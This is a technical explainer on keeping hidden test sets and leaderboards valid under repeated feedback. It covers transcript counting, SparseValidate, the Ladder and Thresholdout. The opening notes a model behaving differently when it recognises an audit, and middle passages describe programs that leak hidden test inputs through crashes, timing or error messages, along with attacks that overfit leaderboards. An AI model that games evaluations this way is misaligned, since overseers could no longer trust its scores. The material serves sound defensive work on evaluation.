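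The experiment by Chen and colleagues gives some evidence about that intermediate case. For each of ten safety failures, such as deception and sycophancy, AI agents repeatedly proposed a training method, trained a small model with it and received its scores on several benchmarks. They never saw the test questions, and the rules barred them from using benchmark data. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark. The method chosen for further testing also did better in almost every setting of a separate audit of open-ended conversations. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over.

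Searching with repeated feedback therefore found real improvements, at least for failures that public benchmarks already measure. A model that recognises an audit and behaves differently during it would be a harder case. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the rate at which the model said it was being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. The paper recommends that evaluators examine training runs as well as the finished model, which may show no trace of behaviour visible earlier. Access to the runs would also let them count the failed attempts.

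### How much each kind of verdict reveals

Software test suites rarely return only a pass or fail. The table compares common formats for a suite of 1,000 tests. The number of possible answers limits how much one answer can reveal.

| Format | Possible answers | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| One bit for the whole suite | 2 | The submission missed the mark |
| Failure phase, with five phases | 6 | Whether the program failed to build, crashed, ran out of time and so on |
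| Time to the verdict, in seconds, up to ten minutes | About 600 | Roughly how far the run got, if it stops at the first failure |
| First failing test | 1,001 | All earlier tests passed and this one failed |
| One bit per test | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | Exactly which tests failed |
| Error text | Limited only by its length | Possibly the hidden input and the expected output |

In the earlier example with six labels, the number of submissions the analyst needs depends heavily on the feedback format. If the suite only reports whether the whole submission is perfect, she may need to try all 64 possible guesses. If it names the first wrong label, she can correct that label and resubmit. Starting from all zeros, she passes on the fifth submission. If it marks each label right or wrong, she learns all six answers from her first submission and passes on the second.

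Software tests give away less than labels do, because a developer who learns that a test failed does not learn the correct output. But results for each test still show the developer where to concentrate, and the developer can keep changing the program until a particular test passes.

Breaking a score down by task has a similar effect. Allouah and Duchi attacked four collections of language-model tests with submissions that sent each question to one of two models according to a random rule. A final submission combined the more successful rules by majority vote. One leaderboard released an overall score only when it set a record. The other released a submission's score on each task unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on every task and better on at least one.

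With task scores, the final submission ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials, averaged across the four collections. With overall scores, this happened in 49% of trials. On one collection, HELM Lite, it happened in 99% of trials with task scores and 1% with overall scores. These attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, far more than most projects would make.

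When the submission is a program that reads the hidden inputs as it runs, its author can also use failure phases, timing and error text to extract those inputs. The program might crash if an input contains a certain word and give a wrong answer otherwise, so that the failure phase reveals whether the word is there. It could wait 37 seconds to report the number 37, or print the whole input as an error message.

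Even a one-bit verdict can leak information about the hidden tests, since a program that would otherwise pass can fail on purpose to signal something about the test inputs. Failure messages and timing can leak more. To prevent this, the owner has to return the same message for every kind of failure, run all the tests even after one has failed, and release the verdict after a fixed delay.

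## Why a short transcript keeps a holdout valid

Every answer from the private tier reveals something about the hidden tests, but the tests can remain valid after many answers if the answers are short. A *transcript* is the full sequence of answers from the holdout set, and the number of different transcripts the analyst could receive limits the number of programs she might have sent. Short answers keep that number down, and the union bound can cover all of those programs.

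### Counting transcripts

Suppose the analyst can receive only M different transcripts. Hold fixed everything else that influences her work, such as the training data, the public tests and any random seeds. Her final submission then depends only on the transcript, so at most M final submissions can arise. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the n tests, the score of the one she sends is within

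ε = √( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) )

of its true pass rate. Dwork and colleagues proved a general version of this result in 2015, and Bertran and colleagues give it in this form. The proof is short:

1. Before drawing the tests, write down the submission that the analyst would send after each possible transcript. The list has at most M entries, and none of them depends on the tests.
2. By Hoeffding's inequality, each entry's score is off by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). By the union bound, the chance that any entry is off by that much is at most 2M·exp(−2ε²n). Setting this equal to δ gives the formula.
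3. Now draw the tests and let the analyst work. Whichever transcript she receives, her submission is on the list, so the margin covers it.

The formula is the same as for k submissions fixed in advance, with M in place of k. After one exact score on 1,000 tests, M is 1,001 and the margin for the analyst's next program is 7.3 points, compared with 4.3 without feedback. The margin is 9.4 points after two exact scores and 59 points after 99, which guarantees almost nothing.

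For b yes/no answers with no further restriction, M is 2ᵇ. With 5,000 tests and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.9 points with no feedback, 6.2 points after 50 bits and 26.4 points after 1,000 bits. An exact score on 5,000 tests carries about 12 bits, so four exact scores widen the margin about as much as 50 yes/no answers.

The number of answers matters only because it affects the number of possible transcripts. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) describes a single query whose exact answer reveals the entire dataset in its low-order digits. The analyst can then write a second query that averages 1 on the dataset and close to 0 in the population. The log-loss attack with prime numbers also needs only one answer, because with unlimited precision, M is at least as large as the number of possible labelings.

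For unrestricted yes/no answers, the margin is not far above the error an attacker can cause. In the boosting example with 4,000 labels and 400 pass/fail answers, the final score was about 10 points too high, and the formula gives a margin of 18.7. Both figures grow in proportion to √(k/n), so a better proof could shrink the margin by about half at most. With 5,000 tests, the margin reaches 50 points at about 3,600 bits, which is less than one bit per test. A cleverer rule for answering doesn't remove this limit unless it uses randomness. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that an analyst with unlimited computing power can push the error of any rule without randomness above 10 points within roughly n·log n queries.

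Hoeffding's inequality is loose for pass rates near 0% or 100%, because scores vary less there. Bertran and colleagues replace it with a sharper inequality for pass/fail tests, which roughly halves the margin at 94% accuracy.

They also apply the theorem to a limit on what the analyst passes on. One AI agent searches for a good model using the holdout set. A fresh agent then receives only the training data and a prompt of, say, 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) describing the first agent's strategy. M is now the number of possible prompts. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the holdout set has 5,000 examples, the margin is about 20 percentage points. It is this wide because M counts every possible string of 32 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. The guarantee covers only the second agent's model.

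### When most answers are the same

A thousand yes/no answers allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ transcripts only if every sequence of answers is possible. Suppose instead that one of the two answers is routine and the owner stops responding once the other has occurred B times. I'll call the second kind *informative*. A transcript is then fully described by the positions of its informative answers, and the number of possible transcripts after m queries is

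M = C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, B)

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j positions out of m. This is roughly mᴮ at most. The point at which the owner stops adds nothing to the count, since it follows from the answers already given.

The table gives the margins for 1,000 queries on 5,000 tests, again with 95% confidence.

| Informative answers allowed | Bits needed to identify the transcript | Margin in points |
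|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 43 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 78 | 7.6 |
| 50 | 282 | 14.1 |
| No limit | 1,000 | 26.4 |

A thousand queries with ten informative answers widen the margin only slightly more than 50 unrestricted bits do. Extra routine answers add little to the margin. Raising the query limit from a thousand to a million, still with ten informative answers, widens it from 7.6 to 11.3 points.

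These margins apply to the final submission. An owner may also want to trust every earlier score, for instance to compare versions later. Kontorovich, Sadigurschi and Stemmer (2022), in *Adaptive Data Analysis with Correlated Observations*, cover this case by noting that each transcript involves at most m queries, so the list has at most m·M entries. In the ten-answer case, this raises the margin from 7.6 to 8.0 points.

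### SparseValidate

Dwork and colleagues based an algorithm called SparseValidate on this count. The analyst asks a yes/no question by submitting a procedure that reads the whole holdout set and outputs 0 or 1. The owner runs it and returns the bit. The owner stops answering after m questions in total or B answers equal to 1, whichever comes first.

By convention, a 1 means that validation has failed, and a 0 means that nothing is wrong. For example, the analyst might ask whether a program scores much lower on the hidden tests than on the public ones. Either answer uses up one of the m questions, and a 1 also uses up part of the much smaller budget B.

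The theorem limits how often an adaptive analyst gets a 1 that she would almost never get on fresh data. Suppose that every question she could ask at step i, if fixed in advance, would have a probability of at most βᵢ of returning 1. Then the question she actually asks at step i returns 1 with probability at most ℓᵢ·βᵢ, where

ℓᵢ = C(i−1, 0) + C(i−1, 1) + … + C(i−1, min(i−1, B)) ≤ mᴮ

This is the number of transcripts possible before question i. (The published formula has i where the proof counts strings of length i − 1, apparently a slip.)

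Suppose an analyst has 5,000 private tests and a budget of 1,000 questions and ten failures. For each question, she states the pass rate she expects from a program, and the program fails if its private score is more than eight points below that rate. A program fixed in advance whose true pass rate is at least the stated rate would fail with probability at most exp(−64), or 1.6 × 10⁻²⁸. There are at most 2.6 × 10²³ possible transcripts before the thousandth question. Multiplying the two numbers bounds the chance of a false alarm at about 0.004% on that question, and at less than 5% across all thousand. The same arithmetic applies to missed problems, so a program whose true pass rate is 16 points below the stated rate would almost certainly fail.

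The budget lasts only if the analyst's questions usually return 0. If half her programs fail the check, a budget of ten failures will run out after about 20 questions. When most submissions are expected to fail, the owner should count passes instead. For example, the developer who keeps revising a program until it first passes has a budget of one pass (B = 1).

SparseValidate does not report how badly a program failed. Dwork and colleagues suggest letting each failure return one of L values, which multiplies the number of possible transcripts by up to Lᴮ. Reporting each of the ten failing scores to the nearest percentage point would add about 66 bits and widen the 7.6-point margin to 10.2. Dwork and colleagues point out that using a separate dataset only for corrected scores would often require less data.

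An analyst can ask about more than average scores. For example, after fitting a statistical model to the training data, she could ask whether fitting the same model to the holdout set gives similar parameters. She only needs to know how often the check would fail by chance on fresh data. This makes SparseValidate more flexible than methods that require each test item to have a small effect on the result.

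### Combining different kinds of feedback

An owner may want to return verdicts most of the time and occasionally a score with random noise added. The guarantee for noisy scores usually comes from differential privacy, which limits how much each item can influence the answers. Differential privacy doesn't limit the number of possible answers, so we can't establish this guarantee by counting transcripts. Even a one-bit answer can fail to be differentially private, for instance if it reveals whether a particular item is in the test set.

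To put both on the same scale, Dwork and colleagues introduced *max-information*. If S is the holdout set and Y is everything the analyst has been told about it, the max-information between them is

I∞(S; Y) = log₂ max [ P(S = s | Y = y) / P(S = s) ]

where the maximum is over all possible sets s and answers y. Suppose there are eight equally likely test sets, and an answer always narrows them down to two. The probability of each remaining set rises from 1/8 to 1/2, a factor of four, so the max-information is two bits.

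If the max-information is k bits, any bad event, such as a final score more than five points too high, is at most 2ᵏ times as likely as it would be if the answers had nothing to do with the tests. Ordinary mutual information, which measures the average amount learned, gives much weaker protection against rare events. If an event has a probability of 10⁻²⁰ on fresh data, one bit of max-information can at most double that probability, but one bit of mutual information could raise it to nearly 1%.

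A short answer can have high max-information. In the example with eight test sets, suppose the answer is 1 for one set and 0 for the other seven. A 1 identifies the set and raises its probability by a factor of eight, so this single yes/no answer has a max-information of three bits. Rare answers reveal the most, and max-information is defined by the worst case. The *approximate* version therefore sets aside outcomes with a total probability of β and adds β to the final chance of error. An answer with M possible values then has approximate max-information of at most log₂(M/β).

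In *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing*, Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) use max-information to correct significance tests that an analyst chose after looking at the data. To keep the false-positive rate at α, the analyst should reject the null hypothesis only if the p-value is below (α − β)/2ᵏ. With α = 0.05, β = 0.01 and k = 10 bits of max-information, the cutoff falls from 0.05 to about 0.00004.

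The main advantage of max-information is that it adds up across stages. If one stage of feedback has k₁ bits of max-information with error allowance β₁, and the next has k₂ bits with allowance β₂ whatever the first stage returned, together they have at most k₁ + k₂ bits with allowance β₁ + β₂. When all the feedback is short, however, max-information gives a weaker guarantee than direct counting. For 50 bits of feedback and an event with probability 10⁻²⁰ on fresh data, direct counting limits the risk to about 0.001%, while max-information limits it to 0.7%.

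Stages that give short answers can be combined in any order with stages that use *pure* differential privacy, the strictest form. Order can matter with the approximate form, which many practical methods use and which allows a small probability of larger leaks. Rogers and colleagues show that this form has low max-information when the data are independent draws, but an earlier answer can destroy that independence. They construct a short answer followed by an approximately private one that together reveal the whole dataset. Their guarantee therefore holds only if the approximately private stage comes first.

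### What the guarantee assumes

The owner must fix the budgets before the analyst begins. Bertran and colleagues warn that choosing a budget after seeing the transcript invalidates the union bound. For example, if a run was allowed 50 queries and ten informative answers but used only three of the ten, the owner cannot validly recalculate the margin with B = 3. An owner who wants this flexibility can divide δ among several budgets beforehand and report the margin for the smallest one that covers the run. Granting extra queries because the analyst seems close to a breakthrough also invalidates the bound, since the original count did not include the longer transcripts.

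The proof also requires that the answers be the analyst's only source of information about the hidden tests. If she helped write those tests, or saw one of their inputs in an error log, the counted transcript no longer determines her submission. If the analyst is an AI agent, the tests may have been in its training data. Bertran and colleagues consider this unlikely in their experiments, partly because their agents improved over many attempts instead of starting with their best model. They also barred the agents from using pretrained models on tasks such as ImageNet, but acknowledge that testing on data collected after the agent's training cutoff would be a more direct safeguard.

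The formula also assumes that the owner draws the tests independently from the cases that matter. Most research on adaptive analysis makes this assumption, and according to *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (2025), much less is known about correlated data. Kontorovich and colleagues show that the counting step works for any data. Only Hoeffding's inequality needs independence, and we can replace it with any bound that holds for a fixed submission. For example, if 5,000 tests consist of 500 independent groups of ten closely related tests, we can apply the inequality to the 500 group averages. This widens the margin after 50 bits from 6.2 points to 19.6.

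Hand-written software tests fit the assumption even less well, because nobody draws them from a population. A developer testing a calendar program might write 40 tests for leap years because of an old bug, and none for a time-zone change that affects users every day. The score on such tests does not estimate the pass rate in use, no matter how many tests there are.

The owner still gets a weaker guarantee by writing a large pool of tests and assigning them to the hidden tiers at random. Hoeffding's inequality also holds for random draws without replacement, so the margin applies to the difference between the private score and the pass rate on the whole pool. That is enough to detect a program tuned to the private tests. The owner has to judge whether the pool resembles real use.

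Even a perfect random sample of tests can measure the wrong thing. Suppose every test of a sorting function checks only that the output is in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list passes them all, and its true pass rate, as these tests define it, is 100%. With a million tests and no feedback, the margin of error would be 0.14 percentage points.

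## The Ladder: feedback only when a submission clearly improves

With SparseValidate, the owner keeps transcripts short by stopping after a set number of informative answers, possibly before the analyst has finished. The Ladder, an algorithm Blum and Hardt designed for competition leaderboards, doesn't need this cut-off. The owner reports a new score only if it beats the best so far by a clear margin. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, this can happen only a limited number of times.

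### The algorithm

The Ladder uses losses, such as the fraction of tests that a submission fails, so lower is better. The owner chooses a step size η in advance and starts with a displayed loss of R₀ = ∞. For each submission fₜ, the owner:

1. computes its loss on the hidden tests;
2. checks whether this loss is below Rₜ₋₁ − η;
3. if it is, rounds the loss to the nearest multiple of η and displays the result as Rₜ;
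4. if it is not, displays the old value again, so that Rₜ = Rₜ₋₁.

Here is a run with a step of 0.02. The analyst sees only the last column.

| Submission | Loss on the hidden tests | Loss needed for an update | Displayed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.312 | Any | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.305 | Below 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.294 | Below 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.281 | Below 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.335 | Below 0.28 | 0.30 |
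| 6 | 0.262 | Below 0.28 | 0.26 |

The analyst gets the same answer for the fourth and fifth submissions, even though the fourth is 1.3 points better than the third and the fifth is more than five points worse than the fourth. Because the comparison uses the displayed loss, which is rounded, a submission may have to beat the last record-setting submission by anywhere from half a step to one and a half steps.

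### An easier target than scoring everything

The Ladder does not estimate the quality of every submission. Blum and Hardt judge it by its *leaderboard error*, which for k submissions is

max over t ≤ k of | (lowest true loss among f₁, …, fₜ) − Rₜ |

A submission's true loss is its loss over all the cases it could ever be given. If the display shows 0.30 and the best submission so far has a true loss of 0.31, the error at that point is one percentage point. The display is far from the true loss of the fifth submission in the table, but that gap doesn't affect the error.

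Scoring every submission accurately is much harder. Under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve efficiently, no efficient method can keep all its errors small for more than about n² adaptive queries on n tests. This result does not apply to the Ladder because it gives no new estimate for most queries. A contest organiser loses little by this, since they have to show only each team's best entry, but a developer can't find out how badly an experiment failed.

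### How large the error can be

Every update lowers the displayed loss by at least η, so there can be only about 1/η of them. With a step of 0.02, the limit is 51, including the first score. To describe the transcript up to submission t, we list when each update happened and which loss the owner displayed, which takes about (1/η)·log₂(t/η) bits. Everything else in the transcript is repetition. Each submission the analyst could send corresponds to one such description, and applying the union bound to all of them gives

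Pr( error at step t > ε + η ) ≤ exp( −2ε²n + (1/η + 2)·log₂(4t/η) + 1 )

Here ε allows for lucky test scores, and η allows for rounding and for improvements too small to report. A smaller step reduces η but permits more updates, so there are more possible transcripts and ε has to grow to about √( log(k/η) / (ηn) ). The two are roughly equal when η³ is about log(kn)/n. With that step, the Ladder achieves, with high probability,

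leaderboard error ≤ O( (log(kn) / n)^(1/3) )

With exact scores, the error under attack grows like √(k/n) for k submissions and n tests, whereas the Ladder's error bound depends on k only through a logarithm. The guarantee is still weak for test suites of ordinary size. For 5,000 tests and 1,000 submissions, counting the possible feedback transcripts directly gives a best step size of about four points and an error of up to 15 points, with 95% confidence. If the 1,000 submissions were fixed in advance, the error bound would be 3.3 points. Raising the number of submissions to a million would increase the Ladder's bound only to about 21 points.

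Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of (log k / n)^(1/2), even for submissions fixed in advance. Suppose k submissions all have a true loss of 0.5 except one, which is better by ε. The loss shown on an accurate leaderboard would drop when that submission arrived, which would identify it. Identifying one of k submissions takes about log k units of information, and each test supplies only about ε² of a unit, so the n tests are enough only if ε²n is at least of the order of log k.

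Reducing the error tenfold takes a thousand times as many tests when the exponent is 1/3, but a hundred times as many when it is 1/2. Zheng estimates that a step of 0.1 requires about 1,000 tests and a step of 0.01 about a million, and asks whether an organiser with a million labelled examples should instead give them to the competitors for training. Zheng knew of no attack that forces the error up to the cube-root bound, so the Ladder may need fewer tests than these estimates.

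### Letting the submissions set the step

A fixed step is hard to choose, because early in a project improvements may be worth several points and later ones a fraction of a point. Blum and Hardt therefore give a version with no step to set. The owner keeps the previous best submission's result on every test and requires the new submission to have a lower average loss by more than

s / √n

where s is the standard deviation, across the tests, of the difference between the two submissions' losses. This amounts to a one-sided paired t-test at a significance level of roughly 0.15. The test is paired because competing submissions tend to fail on the same items. Looking only at the differences removes this shared variation and makes smaller improvements detectable.

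For pass/fail tests, if the two submissions get different results on d tests, the new one must lead by more than about √d tests. With 4,000 tests, a small revision that changes 200 results needs a lead of 15 tests, or about 0.4 percentage points. A completely new model that changes 2,000 results needs a lead of 45 tests, or 1.1 percentage points.

Blum and Hardt call this use of the t-test "primarily heuristic". The t-test assumes that the submission does not depend on the tests, which is false once the analyst has seen feedback. The owner also repeats the t-test many times without correcting for the repetition. The cube-root guarantee does not cover this version of the Ladder.

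The difference matters when an analyst tries to recover the holdout labels by flipping her predictions one at a time. With 1,000 labels and a fixed step of 0.01, a flip changes the loss by 0.001, so the displayed loss stays the same whether the flip was right or wrong. She could look for a submission that is one label short of an update, where single flips become informative again. But after each update she needs about ten more correct labels to trigger the next, and there can be at most 101 updates.

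The self-adjusting version only just stops single flips. One flip changes one result, so d = 1 and the submission must lead by more than one test, but a correct flip gains exactly one. If the analyst changes two labels at once and both changes are right, she gains two tests when she needs only 1.41, so the owner reports the improvement. This explains why Zheng could climb this version by swapping a 1 and a 0 in each submission.

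Zheng's own simplification keeps a fixed step, η, but drops the separate margin. The owner displays the best score so far, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. The displayed score changes only when a new score beats it by half a step, so the rounding acts as a margin.

### An attack and a real contest

Blum and Hardt tested the self-adjusting version against the boosting attack, again using 4,000 hidden labels. The attacker could no longer keep every random vector with a loss below one half, because most of the losses were never displayed. They gave the attacker a better strategy for this setting: combining only the vectors that had set a new record. Even so, the final submission's displayed loss was no further from its true loss than would be expected from luck among that many random vectors.

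The attack fails because new best scores soon become rare. Among 400 random vectors, only six or seven on average would beat all earlier ones, even if the Ladder required no minimum improvement. The original attack used about 200 vectors in its vote.

*Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) simulated an attacker who sent 8,000 queries to a hidden set of 200 items. When the attacker received exact scores, the overfitting gap was 3.24, above the validity threshold of 1.64, and the attacker won in all 20 runs. The gap was zero with either the Ladder or plain rounding, so this attack can't show whether the Ladder protects better than rounding.

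A leaderboard must also work for honest competitors. Blum and Hardt obtained the 1,830 entries that 200 teams had submitted to Kaggle's Photo Quality Prediction contest, which had 3,600 test items in the private tier and 8,400 in the final tier. They replayed the 1,785 entries they could process and recomputed both rankings with the self-adjusting Ladder.

The rankings hardly changed. In the final tier's top ten, the sixth and eighth entries swapped places. In the private tier, the fifth entry fell to seventh, and the two below it each moved up one place. To see whether such changes matter, Blum and Hardt compared the leading entry in the private tier with each of the next nine, using the final tier's data. After a correction for multiple comparisons, only the entries ranked eighth and ninth differed significantly from the leader. The data could therefore barely distinguish the entries that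 changed places.

The replay shows that the Ladder does little harm to an ordinary contest, but it is poor evidence that the Ladder prevents overfitting, since there was almost none to prevent. Losses in the private tier were slightly higher than in the final tier, by an amount that random splitting could explain. The competitors had also been reacting to Kaggle's exact scores, so their old entries can't show what they would have submitted with less feedback. Blum and Hardt name a trial in a live contest as a next step.

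### One bit and two caps

Bertran and colleagues tell their AI agents only whether a submission beats the running best, which is a Ladder without a margin. On its own, this rule would allow thousands of improvements on a suite of 5,000 tests, so the transcript count would give almost no protection. Their caps of 50 queries and seven improvements per run provide the protection.

Their bound covers every version that became the running best. The analyst's j-th best version depends only on when the first j improvements happened. The first query always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to beat, so the other j − 1 improvements fall somewhere among the remaining 49 queries. The number of possible transcripts is

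Nⱼ = C(49, j − 1)

If the owner divides a 5% risk of error equally among the seven improvements, each gets δⱼ = 0.05/7, and the margin for the j-th is

εⱼ = √( ln(2Nⱼ/δⱼ) / (2n) )

With 5,000 tests, the margin for the first improvement (N₁ = 1) is √( ln(280) / 10,000 ), or 2.4 points. For the seventh, N₇ is about 14 million and the margin is 4.7 points.

| Improvement | Possible transcripts | Margin in points |
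|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 49 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 1,176 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 18,424 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 211,876 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 1,906,884 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 13,983,816 | 4.7 |

Fifty unrestricted bits would give a margin of 6.2 points for the final version alone. The seven margins all hold at the same time, so the owner can also use them to check for progress. Suppose the first version passes 80% of the private tests and the seventh passes 90%. The first version's true pass rate then lies between 77.6% and 82.4%, and the seventh's lies between 85.3% and 94.7%. These intervals do not overlap, so the improvement is real. The analyst never sees these scores during the run.

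The cap also stops single-flip recovery, but it does so by ending the run early, whereas a margin hides individual labels. If the analyst began with a random guess, about half her flips will be improvements, so the run ends after about 12 flips, when she knows about 12 of the 5,000 labels.

The disadvantage is that honest progress uses up the same budget. Bertran and colleagues' AI agents used all seven improvements on four of the five classification datasets tried, which ended the run. An analyst who starts from a weak baseline can use up the whole budget on easy gains, so it makes sense to submit a reasonably good program first.

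### Several accounts

Contest organisers usually run a separate Ladder for each team, and this fails if a competitor opens extra accounts. Zheng extends the transcript count to this case. With M accounts there can be up to M/η updates in total, and the bound on the error becomes

O( (M · log k / n)^(1/3) )

The error bound depends on the number of submissions only through a logarithm, but it grows faster with the number of accounts. Eight accounts double the bound, and restoring the original accuracy takes eight times as many tests. If a competitor opens a new account for every submission, the Ladder works like an ordinary leaderboard, because an account's first submission always gets a score. The boosting attack then succeeds again.

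To prevent the damage Zheng measured, Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team. The organiser compares a new submission with the first place, then the second, and so on until the submission clearly beats one of them. A ten-place leaderboard then has ten Ladders, no matter how many accounts there are. For a private tier with a single development team, one shared Ladder is enough.

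### The shaky ladder

The boosting attack fails against the Ladder because the attacker's submissions stop beating the best score by enough to get feedback. Hardt gets around this by using labels the analyst already knows to bring the score of each new random guess close to the threshold for the next update. With a step of α, this allows about 1/α measurements. Combining them by majority vote biases the final score by about √(1/(αn)), which is as large as the step when α is about n^(−1/3).

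Hardt proves that no leaderboard can beat the cube-root rate if the losses it reports are always close to the actual losses on the hidden tests. Both of Blum and Hardt's versions meet this condition, so a better proof could not improve their rate. To do better, the owner has to make the reported losses less accurate.

Hardt's *shaky ladder* adds random noise in two places. The owner compares a noisy version of the new loss with a noisy threshold and, if the submission passes, releases the loss with fresh noise added. The analysis uses differential privacy instead of transcript counting. Let e measure how much each answer may depend on any one test, so that a smaller e means more noise. Ignoring logarithms:

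- the noise is about 1/(en), and the step must be at least as large;
- a step of this size allows about en updates;
- the possible overfitting is about e times the square root of the number of updates, or e^(3/2)·n^(1/2).

When e = n^(−3/5), the step and the overfitting are both about n^(−0.4). The leaderboard error is then also of this order, up to logarithmic factors, compared with n^(−0.33) for the original Ladder. Hardt conjectures that n^(−0.5) may be achievable, but any improvement on n^(−0.4) would also improve the best known methods for answering general adaptive queries, so it will probably be difficult.

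The theorem is of little direct use at practical sizes. For 5,000 tests, 1,000 submissions and 95% confidence, the settings in the proof give a step of about 68 percentage points. Hardt notes that these settings were chosen to make the proof work, and uses simulations to find how much noise is needed in practice. Noise about three times as large as the chance variation in a random guess's score mostly neutralised the majority attack. For 4,000 labels, this noise has a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. It cuts the attacker's advantage to about a third, by the approximation used earlier for the boosting attack, so the attacker would need ten times as many submissions to get the same result.

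### Several criteria, and gains that go unreported

The Ladder assumes that everyone agrees which submission is best. When users weight several criteria differently, a submission that is useless under one weighting may be the best under another. Allouah and Duchi give an example with two criteria, in which the first submission has losses of 0 and 1 and the second has losses of 1 and 0. If the current user cares only about the first criterion, an ordinary Ladder discards the second submission, although it would be perfect for a user who cares only about the second criterion.

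Their *Frontier Ladder* therefore checks whether a submission beats all earlier ones by a margin under at least one permitted weighting, and adds noise to the comparison and to the losses it retains. This fixes the discarding problem but allows more updates. With a step of 0.02, the maximum is 51 updates for one criterion and 251 for five criteria that users can consult only one at a time. If users may combine the criteria in any proportions, the number of updates can grow exponentially with the number of criteria.

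A larger step reduces the number of updates but also hides more real progress. Suppose the owner uses a two-point step, and a developer makes ten changes that each lower the loss on the hidden tests by 0.3 points. The loss falls by three points in total, but the developer sees only one update. Small gains eventually add up to a visible improvement because each new loss is compared with the displayed one, but the developer can't tell which changes produced it. If one of the ten had made the program slightly worse, the display would probably have looked the same.

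The self-adjusting version also misses some real gains because scores are noisy. Suppose a change alters 200 of 4,000 results and truly improves the pass rate by half a point. Its expected lead is 20 tests, with a standard deviation of about 14, and the owner reports it only if the lead is more than 14. This happens about two times in three. A change that alters as many results without any real benefit is reported about one time in six.

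Allouah and Duchi measured this trade-off in their attacks on language-model benchmarks. On HELM Capabilities, a collection of five tasks, they released a result only if it beat all earlier released results by more than half a percentage point. The share of trials in which the attacker's final submission ranked first only on the reused questions fell from 56% to 8% when they released overall scores, and from 93% to 67% when they released task scores. Larger margins reduced this share further, but beyond a certain size they made the published best scores less accurate because they also withheld real improvements.

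## Thresholdout and the limits of any feedback rule

Dwork and colleagues published Thresholdout alongside SparseValidate. Unlike the Ladder, which gives a developer no number for a submission that fails to set a record, Thresholdout returns a number for every submission until a budget runs out. It compares a submission's training and holdout scores and reveals the holdout score only when the two disagree. Its guarantee comes from random noise rather than from counting transcripts.

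### Answers that barely depend on any one item

Differential privacy began as a way to release statistics about a group while hiding the data of each individual. Take two holdout sets, S and S′, that differ in a single item. A randomised procedure A is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible answers,

Pr( A(S) ∈ O ) ≤ e^ε · Pr( A(S′) ∈ O )

When ε is small, someone who sees the answer can hardly tell which of the two sets produced it. The approximate form of the definition adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side.

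An owner can meet this definition by adding noise to a score. Replacing one of 5,000 tests changes a pass rate by at most 1/5,000. If the noise follows a Laplace distribution, whose density at x is proportional to exp(−|x|/b), that change shifts the probability of any answer by a factor of at most exp(1/(5,000·b)). With b = 0.01, the noise is about one percentage point, ε is 0.02, and the factor is about 1.02.

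This prevents overfitting because no single test can much affect the program a developer writes after reading the noisy score. If the owner had replaced test 17 with a new one before computing the score, the developer's program would not depend on the original test 17 and would be as likely to pass it as any new case. The replacement changes the probability of each possible score, and so of each program she might write, by a factor of at most 1.02. Her actual program is therefore at most 1.02 times as likely to pass test 17 as a new case. The same holds for every other test, so on average her program's score is at most 1.02 times its true pass rate.

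Dwork and colleagues also show that if all the feedback together is τ-differentially private, the score of her final program exceeds its true pass rate by τ or more with probability at most 3·exp(−τ²n). For τ = 0.05 and 5,000 tests, this bound is about one in 90,000. It holds however she uses the answers, because no calculation on a private answer can make it less private.

Several private answers reveal more than one answer does, and the simplest bound adds up their values of ε. By that bound, only two scores with one-point noise fit within a total of 0.05. Counting transcripts already gives a margin of 4.5 points for two exact scores, so noise helps little with so few answers. It helps more with many answers, because under the approximate form the total grows roughly like the square root of their number. For 10,000 answers with ε = 0.001 each, simple addition gives a total of 10, while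 this finer bound gives 0.54 with δ set to one in a million.

This square root determines how many noisy scores an owner can release. With noise of a fixed size σ, each score has a privacy loss of about 1/(σn), and k scores together have a loss of about √k/(σn). The total stays small as long as k is well below n², whereas transcript counting stops giving a useful guarantee after roughly n unrestricted bits.

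### How Thresholdout works

The owner sets a threshold T, a noise scale σ and a budget B. A query is any function that gives each item a value between 0 and 1, such as whether a predictor classifies it correctly. For each query, the owner:

1. computes its mean on the training set and on the holdout set;
2. adds noise to T and checks whether the two means differ by more than the result;
3. if they don't, returns the training mean;
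4. if they do, returns the holdout mean plus fresh noise and reduces the budget by one.

The noise on the threshold has one part, γ, that stays the same until a query uses some budget, and another, η, that is new for every query. The table shows two predictors, with T = 4 points, σ = 0.2 points and a starting budget of ten.

| | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the training set | 71.0% | 83.0% |
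| Accuracy on the holdout set | 69.0% | 74.0% |
| Difference | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| Threshold with noise | 4.0 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 3.7 | 4.0 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 5.2 |
| Answer | 71.0%, the training value | 74.0% − 0.3 = 73.7% |
| Budget left | 10 | 9 |

The analyst could have computed the answer for predictor A herself, so she learns only that the holdout set roughly agrees with it. For predictor B, she learns that the training score was nine points too high and gets a usable score to replace it.

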